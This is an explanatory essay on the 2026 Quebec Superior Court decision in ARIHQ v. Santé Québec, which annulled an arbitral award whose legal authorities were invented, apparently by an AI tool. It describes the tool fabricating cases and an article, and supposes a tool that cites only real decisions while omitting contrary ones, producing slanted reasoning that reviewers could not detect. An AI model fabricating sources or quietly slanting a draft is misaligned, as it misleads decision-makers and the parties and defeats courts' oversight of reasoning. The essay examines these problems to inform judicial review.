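In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award that depended heavily on invented citations. The case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), concerned a care home that claimed about $1.2 million from a public health centre. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the home's association had given notice long after a 90-day limit in its agreement. The home and the association then asked the court to annul the award.

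Quebec's courts may not review whether an arbitrator was right. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument that the time limit violated public policy, and noted that the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable notice requirement. The result was therefore at least defensible. But every authority Jeanniot cited as legal support was false. Nobody could find the article he quoted. Three court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. An arbitral award he cited for a 30-day contractual limit did not exist either, and the real decision with the most similar number concerned a statutory limit.

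Sheehan inferred from this, without expert evidence, that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority to an AI tool. Blake (2026) points out in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* that the false references were the proof that AI had written the reasons. Sheehan's inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the award would have contained the same false references if an arbitrator had studied the file, reached his own conclusion and used AI only to find support for it.

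As a further argument for making arbitrators write their own reasons, the Quebec Superior Court quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Sheehan thought that looking up the real decisions might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. He accepted that the outcome might differ where AI played a minor part or the false references mattered less. He also allowed the use of clerks, research assistants and help with citations, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting.

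Jeanniot's award was overturned because the AI tool cited decisions that don't exist. The tool could instead have cited only real decisions, including the Court of Appeal's ruling on notice requirements, and left out an award in which another arbitrator reached the opposite conclusion on the same issue. Jeanniot could have signed that version after the same amount of thought, but the care home would have had no proof that he used AI, and the court could not have corrected his reasoning.

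Sheehan describes invented citations as hard to recognise without careful checking, but looking up the reference number shows whether the cited case exists. To find slanted reasoning, a second person has to read the file without the draft, reach a conclusion, and compare it with the draft, which takes about as much work as judging the case again. Even then, a different conclusion may reflect disagreement with the judge rather than a slant in the draft. As tools invent fewer cases, courts will lose this evidence of poor review, even though judges may be reading the drafts no more closely than before.
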